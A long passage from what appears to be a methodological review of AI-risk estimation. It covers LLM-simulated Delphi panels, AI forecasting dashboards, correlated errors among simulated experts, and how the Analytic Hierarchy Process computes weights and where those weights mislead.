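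For the figures without AI, the team relied on past cases and had an expert review each model. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person, and smaller errors would be harder to spot. Reviewers who start from a finished model may also keep their own estimates too close to its figures.

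In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage, and AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks raised it further. In some scenarios AI mostly increased the number of attacks, and in others their success rate or the damage they caused. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders don't adapt, both of which push the estimates up. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

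Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, which involved ransomware. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five cybersecurity specialists. They ran the simulated panel for a single round because a second one hadn't improved the estimates. The simulated panel also answered the ransomware scenario, where its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying three factors that are each 70 percent too low gives a total about 37 times too low, so it isn't surprising that the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

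The simulated ranges probably also distorted some results. AI appeared to reduce the risk in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Another reason was that their ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than those for the case without AI, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

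### Scalable Delphi

In a study first released in February 2026, Lorenz and Fritz simulated the whole Delphi procedure with a language model. The model plays five experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, who all receive the same evidence. Another copy of the model organises the panel and writes the feedback between rounds. Repeating the ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $10.94.

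Nobody knows the true chance that a particular kind of attack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for similar questions with known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks that other researchers had already run on AI systems, hid one result at a time and asked the panel to predict it from the rest. For GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other systems' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

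The panels were also well calibrated. When the researchers grouped predictions of similar size, each group's average prediction differed from the actual success rate by 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. The panels' ranges were much less reliable, since they contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases.

The models' predictions don't seem to be just memorized results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench scores without supplying any other results, the errors were about three to four times larger. When they instead hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the predictions became almost worthless, as one would expect if the panel had relied on knowledge of the systems.

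But predicting a hidden benchmark score is easier than estimating the risk of an attack. A panel that knows the scores of a slightly weaker and a slightly stronger system can choose a number in between. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden system was better than any the panel had seen. Risk models depend on that kind of extrapolation because they estimate what AI more capable than today's would do. The benchmark tests also used only one round, so the correlations can't show whether Delphi feedback improves the models' first answers.

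Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with people. In the March 2025 study, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of the human panels by 5 points on average, much less than the two human panels differed from each other. Opus 4.1's panel differed from the same human panel by 12.8 points. In the ransomware study, the simulated panels' estimates were close to the humans' for probabilities but not always for quantities. The table gives the panels' final medians for AI at the highest capability level. The products are a rough guide, since multiplying medians doesn't give the median total.

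| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Both models received the same information and mentioned the same obstacles, such as police action, but Opus 4.1's estimates implied 19 times as many attempts as GPT-5.1's. The Opus 4.1 panel's estimates were also far higher than the human panel's, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5's were lower than the human panel's in the SaferAI study. Simulated panels therefore do not always estimate lower risk than human ones.

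The third comparison was with a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. One advantage of a simulated panel is that researchers can easily run it again. When they did so with measurements made since the original study, the panel's medians fell by 11 to 28 percent.

### AIRO

The Forecasting Research Institute uses language models differently in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of headline forecasts launched in September and updated every week. Each model searches the web independently and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The models don't play roles, exchange arguments or revise their answers after seeing a group result. The institute takes the unweighted median of four models' forecasts and also publishes each model's forecasts separately.

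On 10 September 2026, that median was a 6 percent chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity in a catastrophe by 2050. The experts on the institute's human panel had given a median of 2 percent on a similar question. Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest of the four forecasts, 1.5 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5 percent. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must both have given about 4.5 percent or more, fairly close to GPT-6 Astra and far above Opus 5.

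AIRO measures how the risk forecast depends on AI progress, though it doesn't divide the risk into steps. Each model predicts how capable the best AI will be six months later, then forecasts the risk assuming faster progress than it predicted. When the models assumed progress at the 75th percentile of their predictions, their forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

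The main reason to take these forecasts seriously is the models' record on ordinary questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That record may not carry over to conditional questions, which begin with "if". Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with staff at the institute, reports that AI models did significantly worse on these questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers there still thought the models were worse at them than the best superforecasters. This matters more for risk models than for AIRO's headline figures, because every estimate in a risk model is conditional on an earlier step or a level of AI capability.

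AIRO also forecasts smaller harms, and people will be able to check some of these forecasts within a few years. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, thinks we might learn something about larger risks from the results. They would at least show whether the models are good at forecasting AI accidents.

### Whether simulated experts err together

A panel is useful because its members make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when the organisers combine their answers. Five simulated experts that run on one language model have learned from the same text, so they may all be wrong in the same way. Suppose that five experts' errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The average of their answers is then as accurate as that of

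5 / (1 + 4*r*)

independent experts. If *r* is 0, the panel is worth five experts. If *r* is 0.8, it is worth 1.2, and enlarging it to a hundred would only raise that to 1.25. Human experts share errors as well, since they read the same reports and attend the same conferences, so the question is how much worse the problem is for simulated ones.

The roles seem to add very little variety. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different roles on the same model gave first answers 2.4 points apart on average, while the same role on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After feedback, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. A panel of different roles on one model will therefore almost always appear to agree by the second round, whether or not it is right. Murray and colleagues had noticed that their simulated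 experts varied less than the human ones, and conceded that the roles might be too similar. They proposed testing other roles and instructions on questions with known answers.

Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first answers and by the disagreement between different models, rather than by the final spread within one panel. This is sensible advice, but their results show that models from different companies can share a mistake.

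The clearest case is a question about the average ransom. The information sheet said that 30 percent of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. All the human experts started from $550,000, as the organisers had intended. Four of the five GPT-5.1 experts and four of the five Opus 4.1 experts instead multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, which was an understandable reading because the wording was ambiguous.

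Feedback then made one panel's estimates worse. The only Opus 4.1 expert with the intended reading was told its estimate was unusually high and cut it from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. The GPT-5.1 expert with the same reading kept its answer and suggested that the others had understood the question differently. When the researchers reworded the question, all ten experts' first estimates were within 6 percent of $550,000. The researchers could find the cause because the models' reasoning was recorded, which is rarely true of a human panel.

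Both models' estimates also differed from the human experts' in the same direction on other questions. Both models estimated that AI able to solve one particular puzzle would help attackers much more than the human experts expected, apparently because the puzzle had taken people a long time. The human experts had pointed out that it was slow to solve but not especially difficult. For sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, both models estimated about 65 millimetres and the human experts 120. The human experts could be wrong about sea level, but the agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems.

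AIRO avoids the effect of feedback by keeping its models apart. Its rule of one model per family is meant to provide variety, but at launch it had two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Models from the same developer can still disagree, since Anthropic's Fable 5.1 must have given at least about three times the probability that Opus 5 did. Nobody can yet compare a forecast for 2050 with the outcome, so it is still unclear whether the models' errors are independent.

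Researchers can measure this now with the benchmark tests, where the true scores are known, by checking whether GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 overestimate the same systems. If they mostly do, adding the second model to a panel gains very little. Asking human experts the same questions would show whether the experts' errors vary more than the models' do.

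## Computing AHP weights from pairwise comparisons

A risk model can estimate the likelihood and cost of each harm, but a safety team still has to decide how much weight to give each one when it divides its budget. AHP computes these weights from many pairwise judgments. *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (Wang and Rangaiah, 2025) works through the standard procedure, which goes back to a 1977 paper by Saaty.

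### Comparing items in pairs

Suppose the team's hierarchy has two criteria, the lives at stake and how hard the damage would be to undo, with three risks at the bottom. Risk A is a pandemic started with AI's help, risk B is an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, and risk C is a small group using AI to seize permanent control of a government.

For each criterion, an expert compares the risks in pairs. If the criterion is lives at stake, the question might be: "If both of these happened, which would matter more for the number of lives lost, and by how much?" The expert answers on Saaty's scale, where 1 means the two are equally important, 3 means one is moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. Even numbers are for judgments that fall between these. AHP treats the answers as ratios, so a 3 means "three times as important".

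Experts need to attach the same numbers to the same words, which is easy to get wrong. *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* (2025) asked academics to compare six challenges that AI poses for society. Its instructions gave "strongly more important" as an example of a 5 and, in the next sentence, of a 7.

Suppose the expert judges risk A to be 3 times as important as B and 5 times as important as C, and B to be twice as important as C. The reverse comparisons are the reciprocals, so C is 1/5 as important as A. Each row of the resulting matrix compares one risk with the risks in the columns.

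| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

A list of *n* items needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 3 for three risks, 15 for six, and 276 for the 24 risks in the MIT Delphi study. Grouping the risks into a hierarchy reduces this number. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from a taxonomy that sorts them into seven domains. An expert who compared the domains with one another, and then only the risks within each domain, would need 60 comparisons. However, some of these comparisons would be very hard to make, such as whether "malicious actors and misuse" matters more than all socioeconomic and environmental harm.

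### From the matrix to the weights

If A is 3 times as important as B, then three times B's weight is an estimate of A's weight. Five times C's weight is another estimate, and A's own weight is a third. If the expert's answers fitted together perfectly, the three would be equal. They usually differ a little, so AHP looks for the set of weights where the sum of the estimates for each item is the same multiple of that item's weight. In symbols,

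M*w* = λmax *w*

where M is the matrix and *w* is the list of weights. Mathematicians call *w* the principal eigenvector of the matrix and the multiple, λmax, its principal eigenvalue. The analyst scales the weights so that they sum to 1.

Software finds the weights in a fraction of a second, but an analyst can also calculate them by hand. The analyst starts with equal weights, adds up the estimates in each row, rescales the three totals so that they sum to 1, and repeats with the new weights until they stop changing.

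| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one step | 0.641 | 0.238 | 0.121 |
| After two steps | 0.649 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| After three steps | 0.648 | 0.230 | 0.122 |

The weights are therefore 0.648, 0.230 and 0.122. To find λmax, take the estimates in A's row once more:

0.6483 + 3 × 0.2297 + 5 × 0.1220 = 1.9474

which is 3.004 times A's weight. The rows for B and C give the same multiple.

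Many analysts use a shortcut, which Wang and Rangaiah also mention, of dividing each number in the matrix by its column total and then averaging each row. For this matrix, the shortcut gives the same weights to three decimal places. The two methods differ more when an expert's answers are inconsistent with each other.

### What the consistency ratio tests

The expert's answers don't fit together perfectly. If A is 3 times B and B is 2 times C, then A should be 6 times C, but the expert said 5. With perfectly consistent answers, λmax equals the number of items, here 3, and any inconsistency makes it larger. The consistency index spreads the excess over the number of items minus one:

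(λmax − *n*) / (*n* − 1) = (3.004 − 3) / 2 ≈ 0.002

This index is hard to interpret by itself, so Saaty filled many matrices at random and averaged their consistency indices. The average, called the random index, is 0.58 for three items, 1.24 for six and 1.49 for ten. The consistency ratio is the expert's index divided by the random index for a matrix of the same size. A ratio of 1 would mean the expert was as inconsistent as random answers are on average. The ratio here is about 0.003, far below the usual limit of 0.10.

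The limit is quite generous for three items. If the expert kept the other two answers, any whole number from 3 to 9 for A over C would pass, and A's weight would range from 0.59 to 0.71. An expert who instead said that C was 5 times as important as A would have ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A, and the consistency ratio would be 1.23. The calculation would still produce weights of 0.27, 0.28 and 0.44, and someone who saw only those weights couldn't tell that the answers were contradictory.

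The consistency ratio measures only whether one person's answers are coherent, not whether they are true or whether anyone else agrees. Another expert who gave the same answers with A and C swapped, so that C was 5 times as important as A, would have weights of 0.109, 0.309 and 0.582 for A, B and C, and the same consistency ratio.

An expert can also get a perfect consistency ratio of zero by answering 1 every time. One participant in *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* did this, and had the only ratio of zero among the people whose answers the study used. The participant explained that any of the six challenges could become a critical threat if nobody managed it. That is a considered view, but someone in a hurry could have filled in the same matrix without reading the questions.

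### Combining the levels

The weights so far concern only lives at stake. The expert next compares the risks by how hard the damage would be to undo, and then compares the two criteria themselves. Suppose the risks' weights for reversibility are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, with the highest going to a permanent seizure of power because it is by definition hard to reverse. If the expert considers lives 3 times as important as reversibility, the criteria have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Each risk's overall weight is then 0.75 times its weight for lives plus 0.25 times its weight for reversibility.

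| | Lives at stake (0.75) | Hard to undo (0.25) | Overall weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pandemic | 0.648 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| B: grid attack | 0.230 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| C: seizure of power | 0.122 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

C now ranks above B, although the expert judged B twice as important for lives. If the expert had instead judged reversibility 3 times as important as lives, C would have come first with 0.48 and A second with 0.39. The expert's single answer comparing the two criteria affected the final order more than most of the other answers did. A team can test its effect by changing it and recalculating.

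### Combining experts

Organisers can merge several experts' views before or after calculating the weights. To merge them before, they combine the experts' comparisons into one matrix using the geometric mean. For each comparison, they multiply the *k* experts' answers and take the *k*th root. If one of two experts says that X is 9 times as important as Y and the other says that Y is 9 times as important as X, the geometric mean of 9 and 1/9 is 1, so X and Y are rated equally important in the merged matrix.

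The ordinary average of experts' pairwise comparisons can be contradictory when they disagree. If one expert judges X to be 9 times as important as Y and another judges Y to be 9 times as important as X, the average of 9 and 1/9 is about 4.6 in both directions, so each would be 4.6 times as important as the other. Svoboda and Lande (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis with AI*, used the geometric mean but wrote that the ordinary average should give a similar matrix, which is true only if the experts roughly agree.

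To merge afterwards, the organisers calculate each expert's weights separately and then average them. One expert's weights for X and Y are 0.9 and 0.1, and the other's are 0.1 and 0.9, so the average is again 0.5 each. Both methods recommend splitting the budget equally, which both experts think is badly wrong. Two experts who considered X and Y equally important would have produced the same result.

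With three or more items, the methods can also give different weights. For the expert from the worked example and the one who gave the opposite answers, merging their comparisons gives every risk a weight of 0.333, while a simple average of their finished weights gives 0.379 for A, 0.269 for B and 0.352 for C. The merged matrix consists entirely of ones, so its consistency ratio is zero even though the experts disagreed about every pair. A low ratio for a merged matrix therefore doesn't show that the experts agreed, or that each was consistent, because their individual inconsistencies can also cancel out.

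For this reason, organisers should check each expert's ratio before merging anything and publish the individual weights next to the group's. They have to calculate individual weights anyway if they merge at the end.

### Delphi first, then AHP

An expert can compare only the items on the list, and the comparisons mean little if experts understand the items differently. Many studies therefore use Delphi to settle the list and then AHP to weight it. *Analysis of health risk factors in the petroleum and petrochemical industry* explains that without this order, researchers may assign precise weights to indicators that are badly defined, duplicate one another or can't be measured. In that study, 20 experts rated the importance of each indicator in two rounds and commented on it. After the first round, the researchers considered the scores, comments and any overlaps instead of deleting indicators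 by a fixed cut-off.

The Delphi gives the AHP stage an agreed list of items, a definition of each and usually a grouping into levels. It also supplies most of the experts who compare the items. In *Developing an information literacy competency evaluation framework for Chinese higher vocational students*, 15 of the 17 Delphi experts later made the pairwise comparisons, and the researchers merged their matrices by geometric mean. These experts already know what the items mean, but anyone who left during the Delphi has no influence on the weights.

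Mistakes in the Delphi stage also carry over, because an item removed there ends up with a weight of zero. A contested AI risk could be lost this way under the criteria in *Construction of a pre-service training program for nursing assistants in China*, which kept an item unchanged only if it had an average importance of at least 3.5 out of 5, at least 75 percent consensus and a coefficient of variation of no more than 0.25. That coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it rises as experts disagree more. If half of a panel gave an AI risk 5 and the other half gave it 2, the average would be exactly 3.5, but the coefficient would be 0.43 and the item would fail. Failing an item because experts disagree about it is reasonable when designing a nursing course, but it is a poor way to decide which possible catastrophes to consider.

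In the same study, the researchers converted the differences between items' average Delphi ratings to Saaty's scale, without asking the experts to compare items in pairs. *Developing a readiness evaluation framework for public hospital-led digital home nursing services* used the same method and acknowledges that it is indirect and not conventional AHP. The experts don't have to complete a second questionnaire, but the consistency ratio no longer measures how consistent their judgments are. A single list of averages can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, so any inconsistency comes from the table used to convert the differences.

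### Thirty-eight people and four AI platforms

AHP studies about AI vary a good deal in how carefully they prepared the list of items to compare. For *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI*, a researcher at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia asked ChatGPT for ten major challenges, then cut the list to six after checking other sources and consulting academics. The six were data privacy and security, economic disruption, ethical and moral considerations, limited resources and infrastructure, social and cultural resistance, and regulation and governance. The study had no Delphi stage, and its items overlap. For example, the description of ethical considerations mentions privacy, so a participant worried about privacy had reason to favour two items.

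The researcher sent questionnaires to 52 people, mostly academic colleagues in Europe and the United States, and 44 returned them with 15 comparisons each. Six people's answers were too inconsistent to use. Of the remaining 38 people, 14 still had a consistency ratio above the 0.10 limit, including two at about 0.26. The researcher reported that the average ratio of 0.093 was satisfactory, but those 14 people's answers were still too inconsistent by the same limit.

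Four AI platforms (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and DedaAI) filled in the same matrix. The researcher calculated weights for each person and each platform, then combined these weights within each group using the geometric mean.

| | People | AI platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the group | 38 | 4 |
| Average consistency ratio | 0.093 | 0.061 |
| First | Privacy and security | Privacy and security |
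| Second | Ethical considerations | Economic disruption |
| Combined weight of the first two | 0.485 | 0.67 |
| Rank of regulation and governance | Third | Last |

The study's abstract says that both groups gave social and cultural resistance the lowest importance, but in the results both groups ranked it fifth. People gave the lowest weight to limited resources, and the platforms gave the lowest weight to regulation.

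The study also describes the agreement within the human group as excellent, because individuals' weights differed from the group's by only 0.04 on average. This figure is hard to reconcile with the study's formula, which adds up the differences for all six challenges. Under that formula, the participant who answered 1 every time would have a total difference of 0.31. The 0.04 is probably the average difference per challenge. If so, a typical participant's weight for a challenge would differ from the group's by about a quarter of the average weight of 0.167, which isn't especially close.

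### Attacks on machine-learning systems

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) prepared their hierarchy more thoroughly in an older study, *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. They wanted a severity score for attacks such as tampering with a model's training data. They adapted the structure of an established scoring system for software flaws and divided severity into four parts: what access and knowledge the attacker needs, how complex the attack is, how well it works and what damage it does. Eight experts then compared the attributes within each part. For example, they judged which of two kinds of access was harder for an attacker to obtain, and by how much.

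The questionnaire calculated the consistency ratio as the experts answered and prompted them to revise their comparisons whenever it exceeded 0.10. By the end, all the experts' comparisons met this limit at every level of the hierarchy. Checking during the survey catches slips while the expert still remembers the question, but an expert may also change a sincere answer just to pass. Organisers who use this check should save the original answers as well as the revised ones.

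Bitton and colleagues tested agreement separately with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement among the experts' rankings to 1 for identical rankings. The result was 0.75, and they counted anything above 0.6 as strong agreement. Because W depends only on the order of items, it would be 1 for two experts who ranked three items the same way, even if one gave the first item a weight of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.4. After this test, the researchers averaged the experts' finished scores.

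The highest scores went to attacks that need little more than sending a model questions and seeing its answers, including some that trick the model into errors and some that copy it. Poisoning the training data scored fairly low despite its impact, because the attacker must first be able to alter that data. The severity score therefore reflects both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. The ranking dates from the year before ChatGPT appeared and is now mainly of historical interest.

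### Simulated experts

Language models are attractive for AHP because fatigue doesn't limit how many comparisons they can make. Svoboda and Lande had GPT-4 play seven characters, each choosing among five ways to protect a data centre from attackers who deceive its staff. With seven criteria and 21 sub-criteria, each character had to make 252 comparisons, which few human experts would agree to do.

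Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation*, went further and had one ChatGPT 5 agent play a whole panel. They studied cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people practise defending against attacks, rather than AI risk. The agent took on four roles, including a security engineer and an operations manager, and compared ten criteria for judging ranges that train critical infrastructure staff. Realism got a weight of 0.317, security 0.254 and cost only 0.016. The consistency ratio was 0.069, based on a λmax of 10.92.

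That consistency ratio is even weaker evidence than usual, because the prompt told the agent to check that it was below 0.10. The agent also produced a single matrix for all four roles, so there were no individual weights to compare. Kampourakis and colleagues call the weights illustrative and didn't check them against human experts.

The weights nevertheless determined which of two cyber ranges scored higher. Kampourakis and colleagues scored both from 1 to 5 on each of ten criteria and reported weighted totals of 3.28 for PowerCyber and 2.65 for ENIGMA, although their published scores and weights give PowerCyber 3.09. With equal weights, ENIGMA would have scored higher, by 2.9 to 2.4.

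### Weights without probabilities or dates

Several other studies apply related methods to AI but don't weigh the danger it poses. *The Application of Delphi–AHP Method in the Priority of Policies* (2021) ranked policies for expanding the use of AI in South Korea, and *Evaluating AI adoption challenges in healthcare using a Multi-Criteria Decision-Making approach* weighted obstacles to adopting AI. *Navigating ethical minefields* is closer to AI risk because it covers 14 risks of generative AI, but it uses DEMATEL, which estimates how strongly each risk influences the others. It also reports results for developers, users and policymakers separately instead of merging them.

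None of these AHP studies elicits the probability of a catastrophe or the date when AI will reach some level of capability. No Delphi-AHP study of AI risk from 2025 or 2026 appears to either. Researchers who want such estimates ask experts for them directly, as Saeri and colleagues did.

A team could still combine the two kinds of result by multiplying each risk's Delphi probability by its AHP weight. Suppose a panel gives the pandemic a 1 percent chance and the grid attack 10 percent. With the weights for lives at stake, the pandemic scores 0.01 × 0.648, or about 0.006, and the grid attack scores 0.10 × 0.230, or 0.023, so the grid attack comes first. This works only if the experts compared the risks assuming each had happened. If they were just asked which risk was "more important", many would already have considered likelihood, and the multiplication would count it twice.

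## When AHP weights mislead

In the previous section's worked example, one expert's answers produced overall weights of 0.24 for a small group's seizure of power and 0.20 for an attack on the power grid. If the safety team removes the pandemic, the third risk, from its list and recalculates, the grid attack comes first, by 0.54 to 0.46, even though the expert's judgments about the two remaining risks haven't changed. This is a rank reversal, a change in the order of two items after a third joins or leaves the list. Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella call it the best-known drawback of AHP.

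### Rank reversal

In *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, Belton and Gear (1983) reversed a ranking by adding an exact copy of an option. Their example has three equally weighted criteria.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Overall weight | Overall weight with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
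| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

AHP divides the scores on each criterion by their total. The copy raises that total from 11 to 20 on the first criterion, where B is strong, but only from 11 to 12 on the second, where A is strong. A point on the first criterion used to be worth as much as a point on the second, and is now worth 0.6 times as much, even though no one changed the weight of a third given to each criterion. Lists of AI risks can easily contain near-copies, such as "AI-written phishing emails" and "AI-assisted fraud".

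*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) reviews the long dispute that followed. Saaty and Luis Vargas argued that a reversal can be legitimate because a new option may change the decision itself. That is true of some choices, such as when a collector prefers one print to another until learning that a second copy of the preferred print exists. The argument doesn't apply to the safety team's ranking, because a pandemic is equally deadly whether it appears on the list once or twice.

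Saaty and Vargas also proposed an "ideal" mode, which divides the scores on each criterion by the best score instead of the total. In Belton and Gear's example, B then leads A by 0.70 to 0.67, and adding copies of B makes no difference. But the ideal mode doesn't prevent the safety team's reversal. The pandemic has the best score for lives at stake, so removing it changes the divisor for the other scores on that criterion. The seizure of power leads the grid attack by 0.39 to 0.31 with the pandemic on the list, but trails by 0.63 to 0.79 once the pandemic is removed.

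In 1990, James Dyer criticised many such reversals as violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. Saaty answered him in the same issue of *Management Science*. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* later argued that rank reversal is undesirable but doesn't invalidate the method, and that users need to identify the situations AHP suits. Mazurek and Calvo add that many rival methods have the same problem. This is a fair defence of AHP against those rivals, but it gives the safety team no reason to trust either order.

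One remedy is to adjust the criterion weights whenever the list changes, as *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) proposes. If the weights are set to 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34 when the copy is added, points on the three criteria keep their old values relative to one another, and B stays ahead by 0.32 to 0.31.

Another remedy is to multiply scores instead of adding them, as *AHP rank reversal, normalization and aggregation rules* (1994) recommends. Wang and Rangaiah warn that rescaling the scores can still cause reversals. But rescaling divides both options' scores by the same number, so it can't change the ratio between their products if the criterion weights and original scores stay fixed. B would lead A by 4 percent with or without the copy.

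### How grouping changes the weights

The way risks are grouped can matter as much as which risks are listed. The seven domains of the MIT taxonomy that Saeri and colleagues used contain 3, 2, 2, 3, 2, 6 and 6 risks. Suppose an expert considers all seven domains equally important, and the risks within each domain equally important too. (Saeri and colleagues didn't weight the risks this way.) Each domain then gets 14.3 percent of the total weight. A privacy risk gets 7.1 percent because its domain contains two risks, while an AI system safety risk gets 2.4 percent because its domain contains six.

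The Delphi panel gave the highest chance of catastrophe to "dangerous capabilities", one of the AI system safety risks. Yet this risk would get a third of the weight of a privacy risk, only because the taxonomy divides AI system safety into more risks than it does privacy. An expert can correct for this by giving more weight to a domain that contains more serious risks, but has to look at the domain's contents, not just its name.

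Without domains, finer division has the opposite effect. If the expert puts all 24 risks in one list and considers them equal, each gets 4.2 percent and the six AI system safety risks together get 25 percent. Splitting one of the six in two would raise their share to 28 percent. The participant in the Serbian study who answered 1 to every comparison weighted every item equally, so the weights depended entirely on how the researcher had divided the list.

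Removing a criterion can also reverse the order, even if every option scores the same on it. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* credits this discovery to Finan and Hurley in 2002. Suppose a team compares only the pandemic and the seizure of power. It gives "scale of harm" a weight of 0.6, divided equally between lives and public concern, and "hard to undo" a weight of 0.4. The pandemic scores 0.6 for lives, 0.5 for public concern and 0.4 for being hard to undo, so its overall weight is

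0.6 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.49

and the seizure of power leads with 0.51. Both risks score 0.5 for public concern, so the team might drop it as uninformative. Lives then receive the whole 0.6, and the pandemic leads with 0.52. The team can avoid this by sharing the dropped criterion's weight among all the remaining criteria in proportion, instead of leaving it within one branch.

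### The 1 to 9 scale

Saaty's scale stops at 9, which can force an expert to be inconsistent. The UK government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of someone who scores A at 3 relative to B, and B at 5 relative to C. A should then score 15 relative to C. If the expert gives the maximum of 9 instead, C's weight is 0.063 rather than 0.048. The consistency ratio is only about 0.03, which is too low to flag the inconsistency.

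The distortion is much larger for catastrophes. The thresholds for LEAP's two disasters, 50 deaths and roughly 800 million, differ by a factor of about 16 million. If an expert compares them directly on Saaty's scale, the larger can get at most nine times the weight of the smaller. REMBRANDT, an alternative to AHP, uses a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps represent equal ratios.

The manual also notes that no theory links the words on the scale to its numbers. Mazurek and Calvo use an example from NASA to show that the choice of numbers can change a ranking. Astronauts compared 20 capabilities of a planned lunar station in pairs and marked only which was more important, or that they were equal. NASA then turned every "more important" into a 2. Mazurek and Calvo recalculated the weights of six capabilities with other numbers. Trash removal ranked above the room table with 2 or 3, and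 below it with 4 or more.

AHP's consistency check would have caught this reversal. The consistency ratio is 0.08 when "more important" counts as 2, but about 0.35 when it counts as 4, far above the usual limit. But the same judgments can therefore pass or fail depending on a number the astronauts never chose. The geometric mean method, which multiplies the entries in each row of the matrix and takes a root, gives the two capabilities equal weights whichever number is used.

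Bana e Costa and Vansnick (2008), in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, object to AHP's standard calculation. They argue that if an expert judges one preference to be stronger than another, the ratios of the weights should preserve that order whenever possible. In one of their examples, an expert compares four items, here called W, X, Y and Z. AHP gives them weights of 0.533, 0.287, 0.139 and 0.041, and they propose 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04 instead.

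| Comparison | Expert's answer | Ratio of AHP weights | Ratio of alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| W over Z | 9.5 | 13 | 12 |
| X over Z | 6.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Y over Z | 5 | 3.39 | 4 |
| W over Y | 4 | 3.83 | 3 |
| X over Y | 3 | 2.06 | 2 |
| W over X | 2.5 | 1.86 | 1.5 |

The expert judged Y's advantage over Z to be larger than W's advantage over Y, but the AHP weights reverse this. The alternative weights keep all six comparisons in the expert's order. The consistency ratio is 0.05, so an analyst would have no reason to ask the expert about the reversal. In another example, no set of weights can preserve the order, yet the consistency ratio is even lower, at 0.03.

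In AHP's favour, its weights are closer to the expert's own numbers in four of the six comparisons. The choice is between weights that stay close to the expert's answers and weights that keep their order. Saaty tested AHP on the national incomes of seven countries, and the weights came very close to the real figures, although Bana e Costa and Vansnick found that they broke the order condition five times. That result supports using AHP to estimate quantities that can be looked up, though Holder (1990), in *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, criticised Saaty's use of physical laws to validate the method. The weight of an AI risk can't be looked up, so the order of an expert's own judgments is one of the few checks available.

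### Adding likelihood to severity

If a team treats likelihood and severity as two criteria in AHP, a high severity score can make up for a likelihood of zero, because AHP adds weighted scores. For example, if both criteria have a weight of 0.5 and scores run from 0 to 10, a risk that scores 0 for likelihood and 10 for severity gets a total of 5.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Weighted sum | Product |
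|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot knocks the Moon out of orbit | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| AI-written scams empty thousands of pension accounts | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 20 |

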